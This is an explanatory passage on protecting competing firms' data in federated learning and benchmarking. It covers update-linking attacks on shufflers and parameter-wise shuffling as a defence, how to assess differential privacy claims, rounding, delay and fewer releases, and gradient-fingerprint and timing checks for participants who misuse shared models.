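When firms choose different noise levels, the aggregator can build a better model by giving the noisier updates less weight, but it then has to know how noisy each one is. A common way to protect the senders is a shuffler, an intermediary that removes names and mixes up the order of the updates. Riya, Kotevska and Sun (2026), in *IntraShuffler*, showed in June 2026 that an honest-but-curious aggregator could still link updates from the same contributor across rounds. The attack has three steps:

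1. The attacker makes pairs of clean and noisy updates, using the published noise method, and trains a program to remove noise. The stated noise level tells the program how much to remove.
2. It trains a second model on similar data of its own to recognise general features of a contributor's data, such as the mix of categories.
3. It compares the cleaned updates from different rounds and links those that point in the most similar direction.

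The attack works because a contributor with an unusual mix of data shifts the model in much the same direction every round, while the noise changes each time. Contributors that add the least noise are the easiest to recognise, and in a group of firms those would be the ones that gave the most accurate data.

Riya and colleagues propose mixing the contents of the updates as well as their order. The shuffler groups contributors with compatible noise levels and shuffles each parameter separately within each group. If Firm A sends (5, 1) and Firm B sends (2, 8), the aggregator might receive (5, 8) and (2, 1). The total is still (7, 9), so the shuffling barely harms the model, but neither row comes from a single firm. In their tests, this cut the accuracy of inferences about contributors' data from 0.78 to 0.33 and made linking updates across rounds little more accurate than guessing.

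The defence needs groups large enough to mix, and ten firms using several noise levels would struggle to meet the minimum size that Riya and colleagues set. They also cite an earlier attack on such mixing, in which an attacker who already knew a contributor's data distribution reassembled the last layer of that contributor's update. A rival that knows the trade well might come close to having that knowledge. If the shuffler colludes with the aggregator, the firms have only their own noise to protect them.

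### Judging a claim of differential privacy

NIST published its guidelines partly because buyers find it hard to judge vendors' promises, such as a claim that nobody could re-identify a person in a database. Near and Darais recommend describing two situations that an adversary would like to tell apart and checking whether the data in those situations differ by one protected unit. If they differ by more, the guarantee does not cover that secret. A taxi company might ask whether a rival could tell a fleet of 400 cars from one of 600. The two data sets differ by thousands of units if the unit is one stop, but by only one if the unit is the whole firm.

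Protection also depends on the period the guarantee covers. A guarantee that limits a firm's contribution each month hides what the firm did in any one month, but not a pattern that repeats every month, such as serving the airport. Two products with the same ε may therefore offer very different protection if their guarantees cover different periods.

Buyers also have to check δ, especially in small groups. A procedure that picks one of *n* participants at random and publishes everything about them can satisfy the definition if δ is more than 1/*n*. With ten firms, a δ of just over 0.1 would allow the aggregator to publish one firm's full accounts. Near and Darais suggest 1/100,000 for most comparisons and prefer versions of differential privacy that rule out such a failure. They also note that a breach of the raw data cancels the guarantee. A benchmarking company that holds every client's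 ledgers, as Agri Stats did, would still have to protect them even if it added noise to its reports.

### Coarser, later and fewer figures

Rounding often reduces accuracy less than noise does, but it protects firms unevenly. Suppose ten firms again report at most 100 each, and the aggregator rounds the total to the nearest 100. The published total is off by at most 50, while the typical error with noise is 141. But a reader may know that nine of the firms' figures add up to 845. If the tenth firm reports 6, the total of 851 rounds to 900, and the reader learns only that the firm's figure is at least 5. If it reports 4, the total of 849 rounds to 800, and the reader learns that the figure is below 5. With enough noise to protect a whole firm, the reader would learn almost nothing in either case.

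Delay works best for facts that go out of date quickly. The Agri Stats judgment relies on delay to make production data less useful to rivals. A city revises a fixed signal timetable only occasionally, so it could probably use data a few months old. But if a fleet grows by 2 per cent a month, a three-month-old figure is only about 6 per cent too low, so delay alone would not hide the fleet's size.

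Releasing fewer figures helps every method that relies on noise, because the privacy losses add up. If ten firms want ε to total no more than 1 over a year, they can publish one total with noise of about 141. Quarterly totals would each need noise of about 566, and monthly totals about 1,700, which is more than the ten firms' largest possible total. In joint training, the noise needed per step grows more slowly, with the square root of the number of steps, so a quarter as many steps need half the noise per step.

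A firm can also send fewer kinds of figure. The city in the traffic model needs to know how fast queues grow, not how many cars each company has. A firm could send the noisy slope with a rough margin of error and keep the sums to itself. The city would lose little accuracy and would no longer receive the number of stops. It could still estimate that number from the margin of error, because larger samples give smaller margins, so the firm would have to report the margin in broad bands.

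### Checking what participants do

The aggregator can look for participants who misuse what they receive, instead of adding noise to the data. Kuehne-Schlinkert, of the German company Katulu, tested this approach in October 2026 for groups with a trusted aggregator. In each round, the aggregator sends every participant a small, unpredictable set of test records. Each participant computes the gradient of the current model on these records and returns a short fingerprint of that gradient, and the aggregator times the reply.

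The fingerprint can expose participants who alter the model to make it leak more. Computers round numbers differently, so an exact comparison would raise false alarms, and the aggregator allows up to 5 per cent of the fingerprint's blocks to differ. On ordinary processors, honest participants' fingerprints differed in at most 3.2 per cent of blocks, while one attack changed 89 per cent. In tests with five participants, the check detected the altered model in all 48 cases and raised no false alarms. But when the same attackers kept an unaltered copy of the model to answer the test, the check detected none of the 48.

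An attacker who only studies the models it receives leaves no trace in the fingerprint. In the same tests, one such attack identified 15.8 per cent of the training records and wrongly flagged 0.1 per cent of the others. The only possible sign is that the attacker replies more slowly because its computer is doing extra work.

Kuehne-Schlinkert tried two ways of spotting the delay. Comparing each participant with its own past never found the attacker, because the extra work was there from the start and looked normal. Comparing participants with one another found the attacker every time in calm conditions. When simulated network delays varied by about 200 milliseconds, the second method also wrongly flagged half of the honest participants.

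Real connections between continents were much steadier than that, with typical variations of about 2.5 milliseconds. But the timing test was unreliable even without a network. When Kuehne-Schlinkert repeated identical runs on one idle computer, false accusations of honest participants ranged from none in 16 to 4 in 16. An accusation of spying could end a partnership between companies, so this error rate is too high for them to act on the test's results.

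An attacker can also avoid the timing test by saving the models and studying them after the round. Stronger checks, such as special hardware or a cryptographic proof that a participant trained the model as instructed, would catch those who tamper with a copy during training, but these checks could not show what a company later does with a model it is entitled to keep, or how a competitor reads a benchmarking report.
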